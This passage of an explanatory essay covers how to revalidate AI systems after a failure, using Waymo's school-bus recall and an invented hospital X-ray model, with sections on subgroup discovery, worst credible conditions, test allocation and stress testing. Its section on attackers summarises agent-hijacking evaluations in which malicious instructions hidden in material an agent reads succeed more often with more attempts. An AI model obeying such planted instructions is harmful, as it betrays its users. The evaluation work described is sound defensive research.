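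Both statements leave room for doubt. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and about 19 weeks passed between then and the end of March. Even at half the earlier rate, slightly more violations would have occurred after the fix than in those nine weeks. The total might settle this, but it is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing.

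Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure. Waymo found the first known case of the defect through its own monitoring, and nobody had issued a citation for it. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the cars encounter fewer stopped buses. Violations per encounter would be a better measure. Waymo's safety chief, quoted by Education Week (2026), said in January that its cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week. The rate may therefore be very low, but a low rate can still produce a steady number of violations in so large a fleet.

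### What the Waymo record supports

The documents show that Waymo's recall describes one mechanism, that the remedy addressed it, and that cars went on passing school buses. In January, a car did so after a wrong answer from a remote assistant, which the recall does not mention. This evidence does not establish that Waymo defined its failure class by one software cause when it should have defined it by the outcome.

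Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two cities had documented 25 violations by late November. The counts may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that many violations had other causes. Any Atlanta violation from before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo may have given one for the Atlanta incident that began the investigation. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, the company said that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not detect the bus's signals.

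Waymo may, however, have identified the right failure class and repaired it incompletely. It found the defect by tracking an outcome, the rate at which its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and its release included changes beyond the one fix. A recall filing has to describe a specific defect, so this one may be narrow because of that requirement more than because of the engineering. The filing does not describe the validation tests, so outsiders cannot tell which encounters they covered.

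NHTSA had defined the failure class broadly almost six weeks before the incident of 12 January. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it asked about any case in which a Waymo car passed a school bus that was preparing to load or unload passengers, was doing so or was finishing, or that had its stop arm out at any time. This defines the class by outcome. NHTSA also counted systems outside the car as part of the system under investigation, and asked in detail about the role of remote assistance. It requested the software version in each incident and the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus. With those answers, it could compare error rates before and after the remedy and then sort the remaining failures by cause.

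### Working backwards from the harm

Engineers can search for further causes before any of them leads to an incident. One method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and describes with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command. The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be a wrong belief or a misleading message between parts that all work as designed.

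In the school bus case, the unsafe command is to drive on while the stop arm is out. A car might give it because its software misread the signals, or because the software read them correctly but gave priority to clearing the way, as in the recall. A remote assistant might also answer wrongly, as in January, or answer correctly only for the bus to put out its stop arm before the car moves. Because the assistant's answer can release the car, the diagram has to include the assistant, and the analysts would have to consider that person's mistakes. Each scenario then becomes a group of tests within the outcome class.

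An analysis like this is much easier to write after the incidents than before, and there is no public record of whether Waymo did one. STPA's results depend on what the analysts know about the system and what they leave out of the diagram. It also gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of scenarios without showing which ones matter most. STPA is particularly useful after a failure because it starts from the harm, whereas an analyst who starts from the August 2025 software change has little reason to think about a worker in Michigan.

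### Letting an algorithm look for weak subgroups

STPA is less useful when the weakness lies inside a model whose workings nobody can interpret. An engineer could draw the hospital's whole control structure and still not guess that the model fails on patients who are lying flat. For such cases, researchers have developed algorithms that search a model's results for subgroups with many errors. These algorithms build on the kind of grouping that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried on X-rays.

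Most of these algorithms rely on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each image so that similar images have similar numbers. Spotlight, which Greg d'Eon and colleagues published in 2022, searches the model's own embeddings for a region where its errors are concentrated. Domino, which Sabri Eyuboglu, Maya Varma and colleagues published the same year, uses embeddings from a separate model trained on both images and text. It groups images with similar content and similar model errors, then finds a phrase to describe each group. For the hospital, a useful phrase would be "patient lying down".

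The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 known weak subgroups. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and named the subgroup exactly in 35% of cases. Domino is therefore a good way to suggest weaknesses, but it can't show that a class has no others, because it missed almost two thirds of the known ones.

People then have to interpret what the algorithm returns. Nari Johnson and colleagues tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 people 40 subgroups that two such algorithms had found, and asked where they thought an object-detection model was failing. The algorithms helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants had difficulty forming correct hypotheses from the images. A reviewer at the hospital looking at a page of misread scans may similarly notice the tubes in most of them and overlook the position of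 the patients. The study was small, but it measured whether people reach the right conclusion, which a validation team needs to know.

Results improve when people can test their guesses immediately. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao et al., 2023) describes AdaVision, a tool built for this purpose. The user describes a suspected weak subgroup in words, the tool retrieves new images that match, and the user checks the model's answers and refines the description. Users found groups with failure rates two to three times as high as those found by automatic grouping. The advantage probably comes from the new images, because users can quickly see on them when a guess is wrong. The hospital should likewise treat an algorithm's suggestion as a suspected cause and use it to predict failures on new scans.

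### How wide to draw the class

If the failure class is too narrow, a repair can pass its tests while related failures remain. Suppose a team had validated Waymo's fix only in encounters where a car wrongly concludes that it is in a bus's way. Every car could have stayed put, and the team would have learned nothing about wrong answers from remote assistants. Because all the results are good, this mistake is hard to notice, and teams usually discover it through another incident.

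A class that is too broad can hide the failure, just as aggregate accuracy can. Suppose the hospital's repair works everywhere except on the 800 portable scans of patients lying flat, where the error rate stays at 44%. If the class included all 10,000 scans of seriously ill patients, and the model misread 1% of the others, the class error rate would be only 4.4%. Testers can avoid this by dividing a broad class into named groups and reporting each separately, but every group then needs enough tests.

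A broad failure class also takes away more service if the operator restricts the system throughout it. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving and leaving. Axios reports that Waymo declined because it believed its updates had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The restriction would have removed service from many streets to prevent a rare event, but it would also have prevented an incident like the one just before eight in the morning on 12 January, whatever its cause. NHTSA (2026) records that in a different recall in 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify the causes.

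It makes sense to start with a broad class and narrow it only on evidence, because the drawbacks of a broad class are visible and those of a narrow one are hidden. The hospital can send every portable scan, and every scan of a patient lying flat, to a radiologist while engineers investigate. Before the hospital removes a group from the class, the engineers should predict that the model will do well on that group and then test it on new scans from the group. An explanation of why the group ought to be safe is not enough. According to the theory about position, portable scans of patients sitting up looked safe, but the hospital's records showed a 4% error rate for them.

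## Setting the worst credible conditions

The hospital now knows which groups of scans to test, but the testers still need a rule for how hard the tests should be, because some scans in each group are much harder to read than others. Testing only sharp images would reveal little about how the model reads blurred ones, while no model could pass on images so poor that no doctor would try to read them.

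### Where the phrase comes from

"Worst credible" comes from hazard analysis, where it describes a consequence. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) defined the severity of a hazard by the consequences of "the worst credible mishap" it could cause. The 1977 edition used "worst potential" consequence, which is a much looser limit because almost any hazard could kill someone. If analysts rated every hazard by its worst potential consequence, most would land in the top category, and the ratings would not help anyone decide what to fix first.

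The word "credible" has since disappeared from the definition. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) defines severity as the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences and, like the earlier editions, rates probability on a separate scale. A mishap is "improbable" if its chance is generally below one in a million. Analysts then look up severity and probability together in a table, where an improbable catastrophe still counts as a medium risk, the same rating as a frequent mishap with negligible consequences.

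None of these definitions is about tests, but the phrase can reasonably be extended to test conditions, because a consequence is only as credible as the circumstances that lead to it. The hardest conditions for the model don't always have the worst consequences for the patient. A sharp scan of a dying patient may be easy to read, but a mistake on it would be grave. Testers therefore have to consider difficulty and harm separately.

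### How other fields set the limit

The British government faces a similar problem when it plans for floods, pandemics and attacks. For each risk it writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains this as the worst plausible version of the risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding, for instance, is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, cautions that such scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

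According to an older description of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials generally included an accident or natural disaster only if the evidence suggested at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of it in the next year. They also had to base each scenario on evidence such as datasets or historical precedent. These scenarios are closer to test conditions than the military definition is, because they describe circumstances as well as harm, but the government uses them for planning and not as a test that something must pass.

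The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a design-basis accident as a postulated accident that a nuclear plant must be able to withstand without losing the systems that protect the public. Accidents beyond the design basis are possible, but engineers judge them too unlikely to consider fully in the design. Worst credible conditions similarly define the range of conditions in which a repaired AI system has to work.

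The driverless-car standard, ISO 21448, starts from triggering conditions, which need not be harsh or rare. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and much of the testing it calls for is meant to find unknown hazardous scenarios. In a validation after a failure, testers use the triggering conditions to choose which features of the situation to vary and the worst credible conditions to decide how far to vary them.

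### Choosing the conditions

The testers first list the factors that affect the failure class. Some come from the diagnosis, such as the patient's position, the faintness of the image and tubes across the chest. Radiographers, who take the scans, can add others, such as blur from restless patients. The list should include people and equipment outside the model if they can change the result. Testers who varied only light and rain would have missed the remote assistant's wrong answer in Waymo's Austin school-bus case.

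Next, testers find out how much each factor varies in use. The hospital's machines record exposure, but nobody records blur, so a radiographer might have to grade blur in a random sample of 500 scans. The records should cover at least a full year, because scans from one summer would miss the winter, when wards are full of pneumonia patients. For a factor that varies continuously, testers can choose a point near the harsh end, such as the faintest 1% of portable scans. The faintest scan on record is a poor choice because it may come from a broken machine, and a larger archive would probably contain a fainter one.

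Testers then combine the factors. Six factors with four settings each give 4,096 combinations, most of which the hospital will never see. Testers can drop any combination rarer than a stated frequency unless the harm would be extreme. The hospital might set this limit at one case a year, or one scan in 100,000.

That limit depends on how widely people use the system. If 1,000 hospitals of the same size use the model, a combination that arises once in 10 million scans will occur about ten times a year across all of them. The developer therefore needs a stricter limit than any one hospital does. Similarly, at two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have met a once-in-10-million-mile situation about every five weeks.

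Algorithms that search for harsh cases can find combinations that nobody listed, but someone still has to decide whether those combinations are credible.

### Conditions that occur together

To estimate how often a combination occurs, testers need to know whether its conditions tend to occur together. Suppose movement blurs 1 scan in 100 and tubes cross the chest in 1 scan in 100. The chance of both is:

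P(blur and tubes) = P(blur) × P(tubes, given blur)

If blurred scans are no more likely than others to show tubes, the chance that a scan has both is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. But very ill patients are more likely to have tubes and may also find it harder to keep still. If half of the blurred scans show tubes, the chance is 1/100 × 1/2, or 1 in 200. For 100,000 scans a year, that is 500 cases instead of 10.

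The two individual frequencies are not enough to determine which figure is right. They are consistent with any number of joint cases from zero, if blur and tubes never coincide, to 1,000, if they always do. The error grows with each added condition. If a third condition is equally common and independent of the other two, all three coincide about once in ten years. If it instead occurs in half of the 500 joint cases, all three coincide 250 times a year.

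The best way to estimate how often conditions occur together is to count joint cases in the records. Counting works well for common combinations but poorly for rare ones. If a combination occurs once a year on average, there is about a 37% chance that a given year's records contain no examples. For rare combinations, testers have to ask whether the conditions share a cause. If the conditions plausibly do, testers should not multiply their separate frequencies.

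British risk planners make a similar distinction. In the method that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, two risks are linked if they share a cause or one causes the other, as when a storm brings flooding. Compound risks have no common cause, but one makes the other worse, as when heavy snow arrives during a fuel shortage. The planners recorded both kinds but scored only single events. The hospital can't consider difficulties only one at a time, because a very ill patient normally has several at once. If all 500 scans with both blur and tubes were portable, they would make up a quarter of the failure class.

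### What to drop and what to record

Suppose the hospital's records show that 300 of those 500 scans are portable scans of patients lying flat. Part of its list might look like this:

| Conditions | Expected frequency | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Portable, lying flat, blurred, with tubes | 300 a year | Test, because the combination is common and hard |
| The same, among the faintest 1% of portable scans | 3 a year if faintness is independent of the rest, at most 20 | Test, because either figure is above the limit |
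| Portable, with an arm across the chest | Once in 4 years | Drop, because radiographers would retake the scan; review if they stop checking images |
| Portable, while a network failure cuts off the radiologists | Once in 5 years | Test, because doctors might rely on the model alone for hours and harm many patients |
| Portable scan of an infant | None | Drop, because the hospital treats only adults; review if that changes |

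The network failure stays on the list even though it is rarer than the arm across the chest, because it could harm many patients at once. The reasons for each decision matter as much as the frequencies, because the hospital can use them to tell when the decision no longer holds. The British planners likewise gave reasons for excluding risks and kept those risks under review. One of their reasons was that there was too little evidence to assess the risk. That would be a bad reason for the hospital to drop a combination, because a condition can be common even when there is little evidence about it, and the hospital may be able to get some evidence by grading more scans.

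Testers can also exclude a common problem by splitting it into small enough groups. The 300 scans in the first row are well above the limit, but if testers split them by ward, machine and hour of the day, each group may fall below one case a year. The limit should therefore apply to groups that differ in how hard they are for the model, and testers should record the total frequency of everything they drop. If the hospital drops 300 combinations that each arise once in two years, it will still see about 150 such cases a year.

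The plan should state the limit as a number of cases, because people easily misread small percentages. The published British method sets its threshold at a 1 in 100,000 chance and, in one place, adds "0.00001%", which is 1 in 10 million.

### When someone is trying to cause the failure

Past frequency is a poor guide when someone is trying to make the system fail. A strange sentence that might appear once in a billion ordinary conversations can appear thousands of times a day after someone posts online that it makes a chatbot misbehave. Excluding it from the tests because it is rare would leave attackers an opening.

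For attacks, the plan has to specify a credible attacker's skill, time, access to the system and number of attempts. For a public chatbot, one credible attacker might be a user with no programming skill, the normal chat window, a free evening and 200 attempts. Another might be a specialist with a month and a program that sends thousands of messages. If the developer has released the model's weights, attackers can retrain the model, so tests through the chat window alone would be too mild.

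Security evaluators already work this way under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, product knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs, and a product must resist attackers up to a stated level.

The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) uses a similar description but turns it back into a likelihood, expressed as a percentage, by weighing attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. A government needs a common scale to compare risks such as terrorism and flooding. Testers don't need one, and to estimate a percentage they would have to guess how many people will want to attack. They can instead hold the attacker's abilities fixed and measure how often such an attacker succeeds.

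The number of attempts can greatly change the result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the US AI Safety Institute tested an AI agent by hiding malicious instructions in material that it read. Allowing 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have been almost 100%, so some attacks must have failed much more consistently than others. Better attacks made an even larger difference. On another set of tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one that the testers developed.

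A description of a credible attacker also goes out of date. The UK Government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious risks over two, because attackers change more quickly. New attacks on AI models can spread within days, so testers should date the description and revise it when a new method appears. The hospital may decide it has no credible attacker, because nobody gains from a misread scan. It should record that judgement too, because it would no longer hold if insurers began paying claims based on the model's readings.

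### Long conversations and long tasks

A long input can by itself be a harsh condition for a language model. The input includes the earlier conversation, any documents the model has read and, when it works as an agent, the results of its previous actions. A short test prompt contains almost none of this.

Some of the difficulty comes from how information arrives. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording caused by splitting the instructions explained little of the fall. The models often guessed a full answer too early and then stuck with it. Testers would not reproduce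 this failure by only adding irrelevant text to a prompt.

Irrelevant text can also do harm. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) reports that 18 models became less reliable on simple tasks as the input grew, even though the tasks themselves were no harder. The researchers work for Chroma, which sells software for selecting what a model reads and so benefits from this conclusion, but others can easily repeat the experiments.

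Long tasks fail more often even if the model's accuracy per step stays the same, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step also falls. They had models look up numbers and add them to a running total, which required no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

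Testers therefore need to measure the error rate at several points in a long task. If the rate stays constant, the engineers have to make every step more reliable. If it rises, clearing the accumulated history or restarting the model partway through may help. The test history should also include some of the model's own mistakes, because a history of perfect answers makes the test easier than real use.

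Longer conversations can also weaken safety behaviour. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. Newer models have improved, but length still affected GPT-5.4 in the *DelusionEval* tests.

A developer can take credible lengths from its usage logs, but it should take them from conversations in the failure class. Suppose 1 conversation in 100 is very long and 1 in 100 involves a user with delusions. If those users are no more likely than others to have very long conversations, the two coincide once in 10,000 conversations. If half of their conversations are very long, the two coincide once in 200. In that case, a test based on the average user's conversation length would be much shorter than many of the conversations where the failure does harm.

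### Objections to the method

One objection is that "credible" excludes whatever nobody imagined. For example, the Covid-19 inquiry's 2024 report on the UK's preparedness concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic because its planning had concentrated on influenza. The report recommended moving away from a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk. The 2026 risk register includes an unknown pathogen that causes symptoms in up to half of the population, which planners can prepare for without predicting which disease will arrive.

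The hospital can do the same by testing a random sample of recent portable scans alongside its chosen combinations, since the sample may include difficulties that nobody has named. It can also learn from failures elsewhere, as the UK Government did when it revised its scenario for a national power cut after the 2025 outages in Spain and Portugal. These measures reduce the problem, but a condition that is both unimagined and rare will probably be missing from the sample too, which is one reason to keep monitoring the model after it returns to use.

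Another objection is that a developer can define "credible" to suit itself, since every condition it calls incredible is one fewer test to pass. The Fukushima nuclear accident shows how much can depend on that judgement. *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2015) reports that engineers originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and that its operator later raised the figure to about 6 metres. A few years before the accident, the operator's trial calculations gave waves of about 15 metres, but it did not act on them promptly. Those responsible had still not accepted that height as a basis for design when waves of about 15 metres flooded the plant in March 2011.

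A numerical limit and a record of what the testers dropped both help because outsiders can check them. Someone other than the developer should approve both before testing starts. The Cabinet Office has outside specialists from industry, charities and academia challenge its assessments. The hospital could ask intensive-care nurses to review its choices, since they know what portable scanning is like at night and have no stake in the model passing. A determined developer can still choose convenient records or an unsuitable limit, but others will be able to see those choices.

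A hospital that tests under harsh conditions may reject a useful system if it demands the same error rate on the hardest scans as on the others. Suppose that each year the hospital takes 300 blurred portable scans of patients who are lying flat and have tubes in place. Radiologists misread 10% of these scans, and the repaired model misreads 8%. If the hospital required an error rate of 1% and rejected the model, radiologists would make about 30 mistakes a year on those scans instead of the model's 24. The acceptance criterion for the harshest conditions should therefore account for how well the alternative performs under the same conditions.

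If the model misread 15% of those scans, the hospital could still use it for the other 99,700, provided that radiographers can reliably recognise the difficult scans and send them to a radiologist. Failing a harsh test doesn't have to keep the whole system out of use, and a developer that knows this has less reason to argue that the conditions aren't credible.

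## Dividing the test effort

Running the repaired model on another scan takes almost no effort, but someone then has to check whether its reading was right. *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a physician needs 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction. At that pace, 1,000 scans take roughly 170 to 250 hours. If the invented hospital's radiologists can spare that much time, the planners have to decide which 1,000 scans the radiologists should check.

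### Four uses of the budget

The answer depends on what the hospital wants to know.

| Use of the tests | Question | Scans the hospital would check |
|---|---|---|
| Failure class | Is the class error rate low enough? | New portable scans, including some under the worst credible conditions |
| Close relatives | Does the same weakness appear outside the class? | Ordinary scans of patients lying flat |
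| Regressions | What did the repair break? | Ordinary scans on which the old and new models disagree |
| Open search | What else is wrong? | A random sample of all scans, and unusual scans that an algorithm picks out |

Some of these questions need less of the radiologists' time than others. For close relatives, testers can use metamorphic testing, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe as checking a relationship between inputs and outputs instead of checking each output. For example, brightening a scan slightly should not change the diagnosis. If the model's reading changes, testers know that at least one of the two readings is wrong without anyone having to diagnose the patient. But a model that gives the same wrong answer both times passes the test.

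Differential testing, which compares two versions of a system on the same inputs, reduces the work of finding regressions. Suppose the model only answers yes or no to whether a scan needs urgent attention. If the old model was right and the new one is wrong, their answers must differ. If each model misreads 1% of the year's 98,000 ordinary scans, they can disagree on at most 1,960. Radiologists could find every regression in the year's records by checking only those scans, but they would miss mistakes that both models make.

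In an open search, testers don't know what they are looking for. They can feed the model random and unexpected inputs (fuzz testing) or systematically cover combinations of conditions. The hospital's list of conditions has 4,096 combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite evidence that most failures in conventional software come from interactions among six or fewer features.

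### Neyman allocation

If the hospital wants the most precise estimate of the overall error rate, statistics provides a formula for dividing the tests. Neyman allocation, which takes its name from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each group a number of tests in proportion to its share of all cases multiplied by the standard deviation of its results:

tests for group h = total tests × (W_h × S_h) / (sum of W × S over all groups)

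Here W_h is the group's share and S_h its standard deviation. When each result is either right or wrong and the error rate is p, S_h is √(p(1 − p)). A group where the model is nearly always right has a small standard deviation, so a few tests are enough to estimate its contribution.

For the original model, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.0995, for ordinary scans and √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.4, for portable scans. Multiplying each by its share gives 0.98 × 0.0995 = 0.0975 and 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, which add up to 0.1055. Portable scans therefore get 0.008 / 0.1055, or about 8%, of the tests.

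The formula allocates 76 of the 1,000 tests to portable scans, compared with about 20 in a random sample. The standard error of the overall error rate, which measures how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, drops only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.33 percentage points. Portable scans get few tests because they contribute little to the overall error rate, which is also why aggregate accuracy hid the failure.

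The hospital can instead ask how much harm the model's mistakes will do. To do this, it multiplies each group's term by the harm of a mistake in that group. If a mistake on a portable scan is 50 times as harmful, the portable term rises from 0.008 to 0.4, and the portable share rises to 0.4 / 0.4975, or about 80%.

| Harm of a portable mistake relative to an ordinary one | Portable share of the tests |
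|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 80% |
| 100 | 89% |

Raising the weight from 1 to 50 reduces the standard error of the portable error rate from 4.6 points to 1.4. It also increases the standard error of the overall error rate from 0.33 points to 0.70, so neither plan is better in general.

The weight of 50 is a judgement that missing a diagnosis on a portable scan is 50 times as harmful as missing one on another scan, and no test can show that this is right. A developer who wanted to run few tests on portable scans could choose a low weight. The hospital should therefore publish the weight and the reasons for it before testing, so that its intensive-care doctors can object. It should also use the same weight when it decides whether to accept the model, because counting all mistakes equally at that stage would contradict the judgement it used to divide the tests.

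The formula assumes that testers know each group's share, choose scans at random within each group, and pay the same for every check. If costs differ between groups, testers divide each group's term by the square root of its cost per check. The harm weight also assumes that mistakes within a group do about the same harm on average.

The most troublesome assumption is that the planners know roughly what the error rates are. The calculation above used the original model's rates. If the planners assumed that the repair had cut the portable error rate to 0.5%, the portable share would fall from 80% to 42%, or from 8% to 1.4% without the harm weight. In the latter case they would check about 14 portable scans because they had assumed that the repair worked, which is what the test was meant to check. It is safer to use the old error rate for the failure class until test results justify a lower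 one.

Even with a high harm weight, the formula minimises uncertainty about a total. It doesn't ensure enough tests to show that the class meets its own acceptance criterion. The planners should set aside those tests first and use the formula only to divide the rest among the groups they can name.

### The dispute over the operating profile

Software engineers have long disagreed about whether to draw tests from the operating profile or aim them at suspected faults. Supporters of the operating profile argue that random tests drawn from it reveal failures in proportion to how often users will meet them. Their opponents think it wasteful to wait for random tests to find failures when an experienced tester knows where to look. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares the two approaches mathematically, calling them operational testing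 and debug testing.

In their model, a program has several failure regions. Each is a set of inputs on which the program fails and which a single repair would fix. Region i has a failure rate q_i, the chance that an input in normal use falls in it, and a detection rate d_i, the chance that a debug test does. Engineers repair a region as soon as a test hits it. In the simplest version, the expected chance of failure in use after T tests is:

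debug testing: sum of q_i × (1 − d_i)^T

operational testing: sum of q_i × (1 − q_i)^T

With only one region, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q. This favours targeted tests at the hospital. A random scan has a 0.4% chance of being a portable scan that the original model misreads (2% × 20%), while a random portable scan has a 20% chance of being misread, 50 times as high.

When a program has several failure regions, testers can find many failures but hardly improve the program. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare". In one of their examples, one region has a failure rate of 1% and five have a rate of 0.1% each. The goal is to bring the total failure rate down to 1% or less with six tests. A debug tester runs one test in each of six parts of the program, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region, and is about 97% likely to find at least one failure.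 An operational tester has a 9% chance. Yet the debug tester reaches the goal only 4.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the operational tester, because only one of the debug tester's six tests can hit the large region, whereas any of the operational tester's can.

Debug testing always reaches the goal if the tester's intuition is perfect, meaning that each test in the small regions is certain to hit. But a 50% hit rate already represents excellent intuition, and it was not good enough.

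The better approach can also depend on the number of tests, because a tester's intuition helps most when tests are few and its blind spots matter more as testing continues. In another example, one region causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and 19 others once in 10,000 uses each. Debug testers are good at finding the large region but almost never find the others. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. The rates are equal after about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 they are 0.19% with debug testing and 0.07% with operational testing.

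The model assumes that repairs never cause new failures, but retraining may cause them. It also treats all failures as equally harmful, although Frankl and colleagues note that one could apply it separately to failures of different severity.

Supporters of the operating profile have a stronger argument when the purpose is to decide whether people can rely on a system. Debug testing may improve a program, but only operational testing gives a defensible estimate of how often it will fail. Even so, demonstrating a very low failure rate would take an infeasible number of operational tests. The hospital wants an estimate but also has good reason to concentrate on portable scans. It can do both if testers choose scans at random within each group and then correct the estimate for having tested some groups more heavily than others.

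### Importance sampling

Suppose the testers check 500 portable and 500 ordinary scans. The original model would misread about 100 of the portable scans and 5 of the ordinary ones, or 10.5% of the total, although its true overall error rate is 1.38%. Importance sampling corrects for this by reweighting each result:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of f(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Here f(x_i) is 1 if the system fails on case x_i and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is how often that case occurs in use, and q(x_i) is how often the testers draw it. Portable scans make up 2% of use and 50% of the tests, so each has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. Each ordinary scan has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. With 100 failures on portable scans and 5 on ordinary scans in 1,000 tests, the estimated failure rate in use is (100 × 0.04 + 5 × 1.96) / 1,000 = 1.38%.

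The method is most useful for rare failures. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 1% would take about 10 million random tests, according to *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019). Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 uses, and all the failures occur in a situation that makes up 1 use in 1,000. The system then fails in 1% of those cases, so testers who draw only from that situation will see a failure about every 100 tests instead of every 100,000. Each failure has a weight of 0.001.

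This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that the ideal q would remove all random error from the estimate, but testers could choose it only if they already knew the probability they were estimating. In practice, testers start with a guess and improve it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), for example, uses the cross-entropy method, which shifts the tests step by step towards conditions that have led to failures.

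A bad guess can make the estimate worse than random testing would. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes under-coverage, where testers rarely draw a kind of failure that is fairly common in use. Suppose a failure happens once in 1,000 uses but the testers' method produces it only once in 100,000 tests, so its weight is 100. In a run of 1,000 tests, there is about a 99% chance that they never see it and underestimate the failure rate. If they see it once, that result adds 10 percentage points to the estimate, although the failure's true contribution is 0.1 points. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) similarly warns that the estimate may not settle on an accurate value when testers can run only a few tests. The hospital reduces this risk by keeping a good number of random ordinary scans in its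 plan.

### Adaptive stress testing

Testers can use importance sampling to estimate how likely a failure is when they know roughly which conditions cause it, and adaptive stress testing to search for failures when they don't. Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University, Ritchie Lee of NASA and others developed adaptive stress testing for systems that act over a period of time, such as aircraft and cars, where a failure may require a long sequence of events.

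The system runs in a simulator. At each time step, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. According to Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the algorithm receives three kinds of score:

- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure;
- a penalty if it ends without one, which is larger the further the system was from failing;
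- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the algorithm scores best when it finds a failure through a likely series of events. It runs the simulation thousands of times, returning to choices that scored well while still trying new ones. It doesn't need information about how the system works inside. The probability score matters because testers can make almost any car crash by having another car swerve into it at the last moment.

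Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In a comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In encounters between three aircraft, the search found a rare case in which the system told all three to climb at the same rate, so they came closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it.

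The 18% means that in 18 of 100 starting situations, the search algorithm found at least one route to a near-collision, however improbable. It is not a failure rate. A later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 0.017% in nearly six million simulated encounters, roughly a thousand times lower. Testers cannot reweight the search result with the formula above, because the algorithm keeps the best-scoring route instead of drawing routes at random with known probabilities. To get a rate, they would have to use the failures it found to design an importance-sampling test and run it on new cases.

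*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) argues that finding the most likely failure puts an upper limit on the probability of each other failure. But this limit applies to each failure separately, and a thousand less likely failures can together be more common than the most likely one. The limit is also unreliable if the search settles on a failure that is not the most likely, which the paper acknowledges can happen. The result also depends on accurate models of how other drivers or pilots behave.

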